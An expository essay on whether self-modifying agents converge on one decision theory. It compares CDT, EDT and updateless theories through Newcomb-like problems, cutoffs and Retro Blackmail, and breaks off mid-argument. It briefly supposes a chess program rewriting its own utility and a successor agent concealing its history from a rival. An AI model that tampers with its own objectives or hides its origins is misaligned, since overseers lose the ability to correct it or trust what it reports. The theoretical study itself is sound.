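# Do self-modifying agents converge on one decision theory? Multiple stable endpoints and path dependence

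## What does it mean for an agent to reflect on its own decision theory?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what will happen. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists mostly start from the same rule, which is to score each possible outcome by how good it is (its utility), weight the scores by probability, and take the option with the highest expected total. They disagree about which probabilities to use. The competing answers lead to the same choice in ordinary cases, but to different choices when something in the world depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, or on a copy of the agent that is also choosing. These cases are called Newcomb-like problems.

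People have limited power to change how they make decisions. A computer program may have much more, since it can in principle rewrite its own code or write another program to replace it. Such an agent can choose how it makes decisions, just as it chooses other things. Some researchers expect capable agents that do this to converge on a single decision theory. Others think there are several stable endpoints, and that the one an agent reaches depends on its starting point.

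### Three ways of choosing

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. One that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) considers the expected value of the world given that it performs each act, and chooses the act for which this is highest, whether or not the act causes the difference. One that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, chooses the best policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. An updateless agent judges policies by its prior, the probabilities it started with, without updating them on what it later observes. It then takes the action that the policy assigns to what it has observed.

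In symbols, with U for utility, x for what the agent has observed, a for an act and π for a policy:

- CDT: choose the a with the highest E[U | x, do(a)].
- EDT: choose the a with the highest E[U | x, a].
- UDT: choose the π with the highest E[U | π], using the prior, and then perform π(x).

The "do" in the first line marks an intervention. The causal agent imagines setting its act directly to *a*, works out the effects, and holds fixed everything the act does not cause.

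The first two theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with an imperfect predictor. The agent stands before a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor, who has been right 99% of the time and has since left, put the million in the opaque box if and only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both.

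An evidential agent calculates that taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000, so it takes one box. A causal agent reasons that its act cannot change what is already in the box. If p is the probability that the million is there, one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. It therefore takes both, and it usually leaves with $1,000 because the predictor usually foresees this choice. An updateless agent compares the two policies as if the prediction had not yet been made, gets the same figures as the evidential agent, and takes one box.

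Defenders of CDT say their agents end up poorer in Newcomb's problem because the predictor set out to reward irrational people. They argue that a rational person facing the boxes still does best to take the extra $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards anyone who will predictably take one box, for whatever reason. Both sides accept that the CDT agent leaves with less money, which is what matters for self-modification.

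The second case is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, with payoffs taken from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015). Two identical deterministic agents each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if they differ, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. A causal agent assigns some probability p to the copy's cooperating and holds it fixed, because its own choice has no causal effect on the copy's. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the agent defects. The copy does the same, and each gets 1. Evidential and updateless agents both recognize that the two choices must match, so they compare 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperate.

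So far EDT and UDT have agreed, but they disagree about counterfactual mugging. Vladimir Nesov devised the case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), with stakes of $100 and $10,000. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) retells it with smaller sums. Omega, an honest being who predicts perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. The coin has landed heads, so Omega is now asking the agent for $10.

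Causal and evidential agents both refuse. They know how the coin fell, and given that, paying loses $10 and refusing loses nothing. An updateless agent instead evaluates policies using its prior, in which heads and tails are equally likely. The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the agent pays, even though it knows it won't receive the $100. Demski and colleagues suggest thinking of the agent's possible selves as a group, in which the self in the heads world gives up $10 because the group as a whole gains.

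Functional decision theory (FDT) belongs to the same family as UDT. An FDT agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm is run or predicted. According to Bensinger, Carlsmith, Demski and colleagues (2021), in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares introduced the name as an umbrella term for updateless theories. FDT and UDT differ slightly in emphasis, with FDT focusing on the agent's choice for every instance of its algorithm and UDT on its choice of a whole policy from the prior. The version of FDT that its inventors prefer also selects policies.

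### Successors and fixed points

Self-modification is any act by which an agent changes how it will decide later, including editing its own code or building a separate system and handing control to it. The successor is the agent that exists afterwards. Let S(X, t, B) be the successor that ranks best under decision theory X at time t, given beliefs B about the situations ahead. The ranking uses X's own standard because an agent that follows X has no other. X is a fixed point when S(X, t, B) = X, meaning that an agent that follows X has no reason, by X's standard, to replace X.

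The copy case shows why t belongs in the notation. Suppose a causal agent learns that someone is about to copy it and set it against the copy. If it stays as it is, both will defect and it will get 1. If it first turns itself into an agent that cooperates with its copy, the copy will inherit the change and it will get 2. The change causes the better result, so a causal agent makes it, and S(CDT, t, B) is not CDT. If the same opportunity comes after the copying, the copy already exists and is causally separate, so becoming a cooperator would lower the causal agent's payoff by 1 whatever the copy does. The agent therefore doesn't change itself, even though, as Soares and Fallenstein point out, its preferences are the same at both times.

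Researchers describe reflective stability in different terms. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT "unstable under reflection". Demski and colleagues say that a property of an agent "tiles", as a tile repeats across a floor, if the agent has no motive to change it over time. *Reflective stability*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, sets a stricter test, on which an agent is stable in some respect only if every successor it will build thinks the same way in that respect. Its example of an agent that fails is a satisficer, which is content with any option that is good enough. A satisficer will build another satisficer, but it may just as readily build a maximiser, since that would be good enough too. The equation S(X, t, B) = X therefore needs a convention for ties. The weaker convention, which counts X as a fixed point if no successor ranks strictly above it, is more useful.

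The test also becomes trivial if payoffs can depend directly on which decision theory an agent follows. If a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT, every other agent has a reason to switch to EDT, and a different mind reader could give them all a reason to abandon it. The literature therefore restricts attention to fair problems, in which payoffs depend on what an agent does or would do and not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem is fair in this sense. Demski and colleagues explicitly assume that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general definition of fairness. In one of their examples, a game punishes anyone who acts as a copy of a particular functional decision theory agent would act. The payoffs depend only on behaviour, yet that agent is the only one bound to lose.

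### Why predictors and copies matter

Without predictors or copies, the puzzle mostly disappears, because a successor can affect the world only through its acts. An agent that already chooses the acts it ranks highest has nothing to gain from a successor that would choose different ones, though it might want one that chooses the same acts faster.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a result of this kind in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, the agent in their model acts on the world and names the policy that will choose its next action. It can install any policy that has a name, at any time. Which policy it installs depends on how it values the future. Agents they call realistic foresee that the new policy will make later choices, and score the results by their current utility function.

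The theorem applies to a realistic agent that starts with a policy that is optimal by its own valuation. At every later step, whatever the agent has observed, the action its current policy picks is worth exactly as much, by the original valuation, as the action the original policy would have picked. The proof goes step by step. If an agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act worse after some possible observation, it foresees the worse action. It therefore values installing the new policy less than keeping the old one, and does not install it.

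This is a little weaker than the wording in the paper's conclusion, "the agent will not modify itself". The agent may still make changes that leave it no worse off, such as a rewrite that saves computing time. The guarantee also covers only the histories that the agent actually goes through, so a later policy might behave badly in situations that never come up.

To avoid harmful self-modification, an agent must foresee how a change would affect its later choices and judge the results by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess program that finds a bug through which it can permanently set its own utility to the maximum. If it scores the future by whatever utility function it will have then, making that change is optimal, and winning at chess no longer affects its utility. If it uses its present function but ignores how modifications affect its later choices, it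 is indifferent between changing and staying the same, and may wreck itself by accident. A realistic program, which meets both conditions, leaves the bug alone because its successor would win fewer games.

The theorem also rests on an assumption that is important for decision theory. The agent's beliefs must be modification-independent, meaning that the probability of the next observation may depend on what the agent has done and seen, but not on which policies it has installed. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption mainly technical, and reasonable so long as the agent's internals have some integrity. But it fails when the agent faces a predictor or has copies. What the agent finds in Newcomb's opaque box depends on the policy it was running when the predictor studied it, and what a copy does depends on the policy that was copied. A successor can then affect the world through others'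 expectations of it or through its duplicates, as well as through its own actions. An agent can therefore gain by modifying itself to act later in ways that the unmodified agent would, at that point, have considered mistakes.

The prediction does not have to be very accurate. With the payoffs above and a predictor of accuracy q, a causal agent that could still change itself before the prediction would gain by becoming a one-boxer if q exceeded 0.5005. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating has the higher average payoff if the moves match more than 75% of the time. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who know a system's inner workings well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. At that accuracy, cooperating brings 1.8 on average and defecting 1.2. Software is also easier to copy than a brain, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, so artificial agents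 may meet these situations more often than people do.

### Convergence and the objection to it

Arguments about where self-modifying agents end up tend to mix three claims together:

1. Some theories are unstable: there are times and beliefs for which S(X, t, B) is not X.
2. More than one way of deciding is stable.
3. The starting theory and the agent's expectations settle which stable one it reaches.

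The cases already described show that CDT is unstable when an agent is about to be copied, and that EDT is unstable before Omega's coin toss, when an evidential agent expects $45 from a successor that pays and nothing from one that refuses. But instability doesn't determine how many endpoints there are, since every unstable theory might lead to the same one. Finding several stable theories wouldn't be enough to show path dependence, the dependence of the endpoint on the route, because realistic agents might reach only one of them. Showing path dependence requires tracing S from different starting points, or under different beliefs, and seeing where it leads.

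The case for convergence starts from the idea that a good decision theory should not advise agents to abandon it. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "we would expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use", and they fault CDT because causal agents would pay to stop being causal. Functional agents already act as they would have wanted to commit themselves to act, so they have nothing to fix, and as far as its inventors know, functional decision theory is stable in fair problems. Demski and colleagues prove similar results for updateless agents. If a capable agent also notices when its way of deciding loses money, and keeps changing it until no change looks worthwhile, it should end up updateless or functional. This prediction goes beyond the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, who are mainly concerned with which theory is correct. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James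 Joyce, accept that a rational agent may want to bind its later self, but do not see this as a defect in CDT.

The objection is that an agent can improve itself only by the standard it already has. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that self-modifying causal or evidential agents "would not by default converge on satisfactory decision procedures". Soares also co-wrote the main defence of FDT. Each kind of agent fixes the losses it recognises as losses. A causal agent sees a benefit in cooperating with copies made tomorrow, because changing itself today causes those copies to cooperate. It sees no benefit in cooperating with a copy made yesterday. A functional agent would argue that the two cases are alike, but that argument relies on a non-causal connection, to which a causal agent gives no weight. The causal agent therefore replaces CDT with a successor, often called Son-of-CDT, that still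 defects against yesterday's copy.

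## What does a causal reasoner turn itself into?

Soares and Fallenstein derive the successor by giving the agent in the copy case two chances to change. At t = 1 a causal agent can modify itself. At t = 2 someone copies it. At t = 3 the original and the copy can each modify themselves, and at t = 4 they play the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. The two run the same program on the same inputs, so their moves must match. (If each could tell which was the original, a selfish agent at t = 1 would do better still by arranging for the copy alone to cooperate.)

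### Two chances to change

At t = 1 the agent makes itself a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. CDT counts this benefit because the agent changes itself before it is copied, so the change causes the copy to cooperate too.

Now suppose the agent missed that chance. At t = 3 there are two agents, and each can modify itself. Becoming a cooperator now lowers an agent's expected payoff by 1, whatever the probability p that the other ends up cooperating, where p includes the effect of any change the other makes to itself at t = 3. Knowing that the other is reasoning the same way and will reach the same conclusion can change the agent's estimate of p, but p is still the same for both options because the agent's decision doesn't cause the other's. Both agents therefore stay as they are and defect.

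The point from which the agent imagines alternatives moves between t = 1 and t = 3. Soares and Fallenstein call an agent's preferences, together with its way of constructing counterfactuals, its "optimization target," and they say that a causal agent's target drifts. An agent at t = 1 can foresee this drift and has a reason to stop it.

A simple resolution to cooperate would not be enough. If the agent made cooperation a habit but still judged everything else causally, it would work out at t = 3 that dropping the habit was worth 1, and drop it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives a similar example. Before Omega arrives to set up Newcomb's problem, a causal agent might pay an assistant $100 to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot the agent unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. If it unexpectedly got the chance after the prediction, the agent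 would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believed that Omega had foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

A lasting change must therefore replace the standard by which the later self ranks its options, including its options for changing itself again. This gives the general rule that Soares and Fallenstein state: an agent that modifies itself at time T should become one that forever afterwards does what would have been best according to causal counterfactuals constructed at T. In the style of the earlier formulas:

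- Son-of-CDT: choose the π with the highest E_T[U | do_T(π)], and then perform π(x).

Here T is the cutoff, E_T uses the probabilities the agent held at T, and do_T marks an intervention at T on everything the successor will do from then on.

Like an updateless agent, the successor chooses a whole policy. It will pay the $10 in counterfactual mugging if Omega examined it after T. But when it evaluates a policy, it counts only the benefits caused by the change at T. If Omega based its prediction on an earlier examination, the successor treats the $100 prize as already settled and refuses to pay.

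### One change or a list of them

A causal agent could also commit itself to particular actions case by case. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, describes an agent that learns in the morning that Omega will copy it atom by atom that night, and that it will play a game the next day with 19 copies. A player who cooperates gives each of the others $2,000, and one who defects gets $5,000 for itself. Each player receives $38,000 if all 20 cooperate and $5,000 if all defect. Omega leaves the agent a book on how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis. Even a causal agent that doesn't care how much money its copies get will spend the day using the book to commit to cooperating, because copies made that night will inherit the commitment.

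This sort of precommitment does not divide the two sides in Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that people who can commit themselves to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. Committing here means binding: it turns the later self into an automaton that carries out the plan and no longer decides anything. (Resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan with nothing to enforce it, is a separate proposal.)

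An agent that relies on bindings needs one for every Newcomb-like problem it might face. It has to anticipate each problem, describe it correctly and spend whatever resources the binding requires. In any problem it hasn't covered, it still acts as an ordinary causal agent. Oesterheld points out that the agent could instead make one general self-modification at time t, so that from then on it does whatever its self at time t would have precommitted to do in the situation it faces. The agent doesn't need to know at time t which problems are coming, but its successor still has to work out what to do in situations that nobody foresaw.

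That work could be hard, because the successor must determine what an earlier self would have wanted in a case that self never considered. Soares and Fallenstein reason about an ideal CDT agent that knows everything about the world and can evaluate every possible act, and they acknowledge that no such agent could be built in practice. A real program might get the general rule wrong in cases where a short list of well-understood commitments would have served it better. Neither method helps with a problem that began before the agent made the change.

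### The cutoff

In Arbital's example of the cutoff, a causal agent gains the power to rewrite its own code at 7am and faces Newcomb's problem at 9am. The rewritten agent takes one box if Omega scanned its brain at 8am, but both boxes if Omega scanned it at 6am. Omega's forecast is equally good in both cases, because even at 6am it can foresee the rewriting and everything that follows. The choices differ because the agent at 7am thinks it can influence the 8am scan but not the 6am one.

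The table applies the rule to a few cases, all faced at 9am.

| Situation | CDT | Son-of-CDT, cutoff 7am | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, scan at 8am | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Newcomb's problem, scan at 6am | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy made at 8am | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a copy made at 6am | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
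| Prisoner's dilemma with an identical program that someone wrote independently, far away | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

In the fourth row, the copy also gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am, and it turns itself into the same kind of agent. The two still defect against each other, because neither one's rewriting caused the other's. In the last row, even an earlier cutoff would not help, because the two programs match by coincidence and there was never a time when changing one would have changed the other. Oesterheld similarly concludes that a causal agent's precommitments do not lead it to cooperate with agents in distant parts of the universe.

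The 7am cutoff is shorthand for causal order. Suppose Omega takes a snapshot of the agent at 6am and works out a prediction from it at 8am. The successor takes both boxes, even though the prediction is made after the cutoff, because nothing the agent did at 7am could have altered the snapshot. If Omega had made the same prediction by watching the agent at 8am, the successor would have taken only one box.

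A causal agent at 7am would not install FDT, even though functional agents end up richer in every row where the two columns differ. It compares successors in the same way as it compares boxes. Whatever Omega put in the opaque box after the 6am scan, Son-of-CDT will leave with $1,000 more than a functional successor would, so the agent expects FDT to lose $1,000 each time a problem of this sort comes up. The agent can agree that functional agents usually find the million and still attribute this to predictions that its choice at 7am cannot affect.

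Once the agent has become Son-of-CDT, it has no reason to change again. Suppose Omega scans it at 8am, and at 9am it considers going back to CDT so that it can take both boxes. It evaluates this policy from the standpoint of 7am. Omega would have detected a policy of switching back during the 8am scan, so that policy is worth $1,000, while remaining Son-of-CDT is worth $1,000,000. If the scan was at 6am instead and the agent considers adopting functional decision theory, the contents of the box were already fixed by 7am, so one-boxing would cost it $1,000.

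The same argument works in general. A policy covers every later action, including replacing oneself. The successor already follows the policy that ranked highest at T among all those it could follow, including policies that involve another self-modification. No replacement can rank strictly higher, so the successor is a fixed point. This assumes that the agent at T could compare all those policies and that its beliefs at T allowed for whatever came later.

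There is one such fixed point for every possible T. Suppose two copies of a causal program can modify themselves, one from 7am and the other only from noon. Omega scans both at 10am, and at 1pm each faces its own pair of boxes. The program that changed at 7am takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while the program that changed at noon takes both and gets $1,000. Neither would want the other's cutoff, because the noon program calculates that moving its cutoff to 7am would lose it $1,000, and the 7am program calculates that moving to noon would lose it $999,000. The programs began with the same theory and the same preferences, but they differ permanently because they became able to modify themselves at different times. The outcome is therefore path-dependent even without considering other starting theories, such as EDT, which has its own successor, Son-of-EDT.

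How much this matters in practice depends on what happens between the two cutoffs. If nobody scans or copies either program in that interval, the two successors will treat all predictors and copies alike. A causal agent also has good reason to act early, because each hour of delay puts more predictions and copies beyond its influence. *The Commitment Races problem*, an essay about agents that learn of one another's commitments, argues more broadly that agents that choose by consequences have strong incentives to become updateless as soon as possible. So the cutoff will probably fall soon after the agent can both rewrite itself and understand why it should, and much of that timing is up to whoever builds it.

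### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that does badly only in problems that began in its past still has reason to worry, because anyone who has its original source code can create more of them.

They start with an ordinary blackmail case. An AI system has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher, who can predict the system's behavior perfectly by studying its code, has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the system and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the system will stop it. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if confident that the system will pay.

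A causal agent pays if it discovers the virus, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. But if the agent can modify itself before the researcher gets the code, it turns itself into an agent that refuses to pay. The researcher sees this in the code and doesn't release the virus. Son-of-CDT handles ordinary blackmail well, as long as the blackmailer's information comes from after the cutoff.

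In Retro Blackmail, the researcher has the agent's original code, from before any modification. The agent knows this and has a chance to modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about that chance and uses the original code to predict whether the agent will take it. If the agent would modify itself to refuse blackmail, the researcher can predict this and will not release the virus.

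The causal agent evaluates the modification, or "patch", by its expected loss. Let r be the probability that the agent in the researcher's prediction declines the patch and would therefore pay. If the predicted agent accepts the patch, there will be no virus, and the real agent loses nothing whether or not it takes the patch. If the predicted agent declines, the virus is coming, and the real agent will lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it. The expected loss is therefore $150 million × r with the patch and $100 million × r without it, so the agent does better to decline unless r is zero. The predicted agent reasons identically, so the researcher releases the virus and the agent pays $100 million.

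The causal reasoner would even pay to avoid the patch. If it is certain that the predicted agent declines, it expects the patch to cost it $50 million, so it would pay $49 million, the figure Soares and Fallenstein give. At r = 0.5, it would pay up to $25 million.

The agent knows that the researcher has its code and predicts accurately, it would much prefer not to be a victim, and it has the chance to act in time. It refuses the patch only because it assumes that the predicted agent's decision is independent of its own, since neither causes the other. This assumption lets it hold r fixed while it compares having the patch with not having it. Without the assumption, r varies with the choice. Accepting the patch makes r zero and costs nothing, while declining makes r one and costs $100 million.

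Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent would decline the patch even before the researcher obtained the code, as long as it expected the researcher to get the original version. Choosing policies instead of single acts is not enough either. An updateless form of CDT refuses to pay in the ordinary case, but it still pays in Retro Blackmail because it treats the prediction as independent of its policy.

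A causal agent might still accept the patch if it suspects that it is a simulation the researcher is running to predict its choice, because its choice would then cause the prediction. Oesterheld mentions this possibility in connection with Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent assigns probability s to being the simulation, and that a simulated agent would care about the real one's money. Accepting the patch saves the real agent at least $100 million if the agent is the simulation, and costs at most $50 million if it is the real agent, so accepting looks worthwhile when s is above one third. But the agent has grounds for this suspicion only if the researcher predicts by running a simulation so detailed that the agent cannot tell it from reality, and not if the researcher just reads the code and reasons about it.

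### Taking $9.99 out of $10

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a functional agent could exploit any descendant of a causal agent, and he uses the ultimatum game to show how. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A causal agent in the second role will accept $1, because the alternative when it decides is nothing. According to Arbital, when a functional agent plays a causal one and each knows the other's code, the functional agent gets $9 in either role.

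In an online discussion in 2018, Yudkowsky put the figure at $9.99. Suppose the functional agent's policy is to reject any offer below that. A causal proposer treats the policy as a fact about its environment and offers $9.99, because keeping one cent is better than keeping nothing. The policy pays because the functional agent can work this out in advance.

Michael Cohen, who expected an aligned superintelligence to turn out well even if it began with CDT, asked why such a system couldn't make itself unexploitable before any rival existed. Yudkowsky replied that it would see no benefit in doing so. A causal agent might consider building a successor that never gives away more than $5. But it predicts that the functional agent will ignore this limit and still reject anything under $9.99. A successor with the limit would get nothing, while one that gave in would get a cent, so the causal agent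 builds the one that gives in. The functional agent adopted its policy because it had predicted this choice. But the causal agent ignores that connection, as in Retro Blackmail, because its choice does not cause the policy. Son-of-CDT inherits the weakness and does not want to remove it.

The argument assumes that the functional agent can commit first and keep to its commitment. This is plausible when the other agent is causal, since a causal agent gives in to commitments it regards as fixed. According to Arbital, nobody has derived a solution for two functional agents. Each would like to commit to a high demand and leave the other to accept it, but if both do this, both get nothing. Arbital tentatively proposes that an agent that considers $5 fair should accept a lower offer of q dollars with probability (5 / (10 − q))^1.01. It would then accept $4 about 83% of the time, so the proposer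 would get $4.98 on average, slightly less than the $5 from a fair offer. Offering one cent would get the proposer about $4.97 on average.

Cohen's main reply was to ask which agents count as a causal agent's "sons". They can't be all the agents created after some causal agent existed, because some humans have already been causal decision theorists, so every agent built since would qualify. He asked whether a functional AI would get one cent because its human creator had an ancestor who followed CDT.

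If the rival offered $5 to stubborn successors and a cent to compliant ones, building a stubborn successor would cause a better offer, so a causal agent would build one. For the threat to work, the rival's demand must therefore depend on who built a successor, regardless of what that successor does. Two programs with identical code could then get different offers because different agents had built them. That is hard to reconcile with a fair problem, in which payoffs depend only on what an agent does or would do.

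Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself, and that causal agents should mostly converge on building it. Cohen was not persuaded, partly because what a causal agent builds depends on the adversaries it expects. He also argued that if a rival picks its victims by the code they run, a causal agent that expects this can gain by building something else. If the rival picks them by who made them, it needs some account of descent, and there may be no good one for agents with long and mixed histories. Cohen's reply shows that whether a successor can be exploited depends on more than its code. His argument is much weaker when one known causal program wrote the successor and the rival treats the result as that program's choice.

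Linda Linsefors, another participant in the discussion, asked how the rival would learn the successor's history. The successor could pretend that it had always been a functional agent, or leave the rival unsure. Concealment works through ordinary causal effects, so a causal agent can see its benefit and build a successor that conceals its history.

The successor would benefit even if its rival were only unsure where the agents it meets came from. Suppose all of them would agree to an even split, but only a fraction f would give up $9.99. The rival would then get $9.99 × f on average by insisting on $9.99, and $5 by settling for an even split, so insisting does better only if more than half the agents would give in. To stay disguised, the successor would have to turn down very unequal deals, since accepting a cent would reveal its origin. It would end up bargaining much as a functional agent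 does, though it would still judge its policies by the causal standard of its cutoff.

Linsefors's point shows that Yudkowsky's rival needs information about the past that it may not have. How often a successor could hide that information from a capable rival is an empirical question, and the answer would depend on what records the successor's makers had kept. The researcher in Retro Blackmail already has the original code, so a later disguise would not work.

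## Do reasoners who start from other theories end in the same place?

An evidential agent that can rewrite itself also settles on one policy for everything that follows, but it ranks policies differently. A causal agent considers what adopting a policy would bring about. An evidential agent considers what the world is probably like, past included, given that it adopts the policy. In the notation used for Son-of-CDT:

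- Son-of-EDT: choose the π with the highest E_T[U | adopt π at T], and then perform π(x).

The two successors act differently in counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega scans the agent at 6am, the agent rewrites itself at 7am, and Omega tosses the coin at 8am. The coin lands heads, and at 9am Omega asks for the $10. Son-of-CDT refuses, because becoming updateless at 7am cannot have caused a prediction that Omega had already made. Son-of-EDT can still conclude that it should pay, because becoming updateless is evidence of what Omega predicted. Julian Stastny of the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses this kind of case in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, which had appeared by February 2024.

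Let p be the probability that Omega predicted payment. At 7am, before the toss, a policy of paying costs $5 on average, and the chance of the $100 prize is worth $50 × p. The causal agent uses the same p for both policies, so it values refusing $5 more than paying. The evidential agent uses a different p for each. If Omega predicts perfectly, p is one given a policy of paying and zero given a policy of refusing, so paying is worth $45 and refusing is worth nothing. With an imperfect predictor, the evidential agent still prefers paying if p is more than 0.1 higher given a policy of paying than given a policy of refusing.

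The two agents can agree on every fact, including that Omega is accurate, that Omega has usually predicted the payment when an agent pays, and that nothing done at 7am alters a scan at 6am. They disagree about whether the probability of a past event should vary with the option under consideration, and more evidence about Omega won't resolve that. Further self-modification won't resolve it either, because each agent already follows the policy that its own formula ranked highest at 7am. Son-of-CDT expects to lose $5 on each such mugging by becoming Son-of-EDT, and Son-of-EDT expects to lose $45 by becoming Son-of-CDT, so both are fixed points.

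The same difference determines whether an agent accepts the patch in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher bases the prediction on the agent's original code. An evidential agent accepts the patch, because accepting it is evidence that the agent in the researcher's prediction accepts it too.

### What an evidential agent wants to change

EDT goes wrong when an agent learns something and then treats its next act as further evidence about the same matter. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with Evidential Blackmail, also known as XOR Blackmail. An AI system has grown rich on the stock market and hears rumors about the chief executive of a company in which it has invested. It puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4%, and a scandal would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who has the system's code and can predict it perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then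 asks the system for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the system will pay, or there is a scandal and the system will refuse. The researcher explains this procedure in the message but doesn't say which of the two is true.

An evidential agent that receives the message pays. Given that it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million; given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. A causal agent refuses, because paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal.

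Before any message arrives, however, the evidential agent prefers a policy of refusing. The chance of a scandal is 0.4% under either policy. If the agent's policy is to pay, it receives the message whenever there is no scandal and hands over $100 million. When there is a scandal, it gets no message and loses $150 million. Its expected loss is $99.6 million + $0.6 million, or $100.2 million. If its policy is to refuse, it loses money only when there is a scandal, so its expected loss is $0.6 million. An evidential agent that can modify itself before the message arrives therefore becomes one that refuses.

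The successor still counts its policy as evidence about the world, but it no longer re-ranks its options after each new observation. An unmodified agent offered the same change after the message arrives would refuse, because it would regard accepting as a sign of scandal.

Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses another case with this structure, a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An ordinary evidential agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, so the predictor usually leaves it only $1,000. If the agent can bind itself before it looks, it binds itself to take one box and usually finds $1 million in it.

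Meacham also takes up a betting example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An evidential agent prefers the Red Sox whichever it hears, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. It can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. An evidential agent that binds itself before hearing any predictions bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to gain $7. A causal agent does the same without binding itself.

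An agent that cannot commit its later self to a choice may pay to avoid learning something. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a case in which experimenters will reveal what is in Newcomb's opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. The evidential agent pays because it knows that it would take both boxes after looking and that the predictor would have foreseen this. If it could commit its later self to one-boxing, it would do that instead and keep the dollar.

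Isaacs and Levinstein think another case is more damaging to EDT, because no later decision is at stake. A prisoner's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that matches the coin 90% of the time, red for tails and green for heads. If the light is red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. The captors then erase his memory of the round. An evidential prisoner who sees red pays, because a red light that might have been rigged is weaker evidence of torture. This calculation relies on a disputed view about how to reason when one doesn't know which round it is. But a prisoner who chose his policy before the first light would not pay, because paying costs money and leaves the chance of torture at 50%. Son-of-EDT would therefore not pay either, provided the EDT agent modified itself early enough.

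Choosing a policy early does not remove every problem of this sort, because the choice can itself be correlated with something that was already true. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* gives a variant of the standard puzzle in which smoking is harmless but shares a hidden cause with cancer. CDT solves the variant correctly, but "updateless EDT", which follows the policy an evidential agent would choose at birth, does not. The feature of EDT that earns $45 from an early Omega can also lead an agent to choose a policy merely because choosing it is evidence of something good.

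Son-of-EDT also has a cutoff, but it depends on what the agent knows at T. Suppose two evidential programs learn at 11am that Omega's coin has landed heads, and Omega asks each for $10 at 1pm. The program that changed itself at 7am pays, because both outcomes were still open when it chose its policy. The program that changed itself at noon refuses, because it already knew that paying could only cost it money. Agents that all start with EDT can therefore end up permanently different, as causal agents can.

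### Whose correlations count

Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that Son-of-EDT is not simply an updateless agent that reasons evidentially. The argument concerns agents that cannot observe or predict one another and whose choices are correlated only because they may run similar algorithms.

Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and each successor can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy a program that always defects or an updateless evidential program. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy an updateless program, and that two such programs would almost certainly act alike. Alice's updateless program would therefore cooperate, since cooperating is worth about −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4 and defecting is worth about nothing. But Alice follows EDT, and in this example she believes that her choice of successor is no evidence about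 what Bob or his successor will do. She therefore deploys the program that always defects, because she expects the updateless program to cost her $1 without making her more likely to receive $10.

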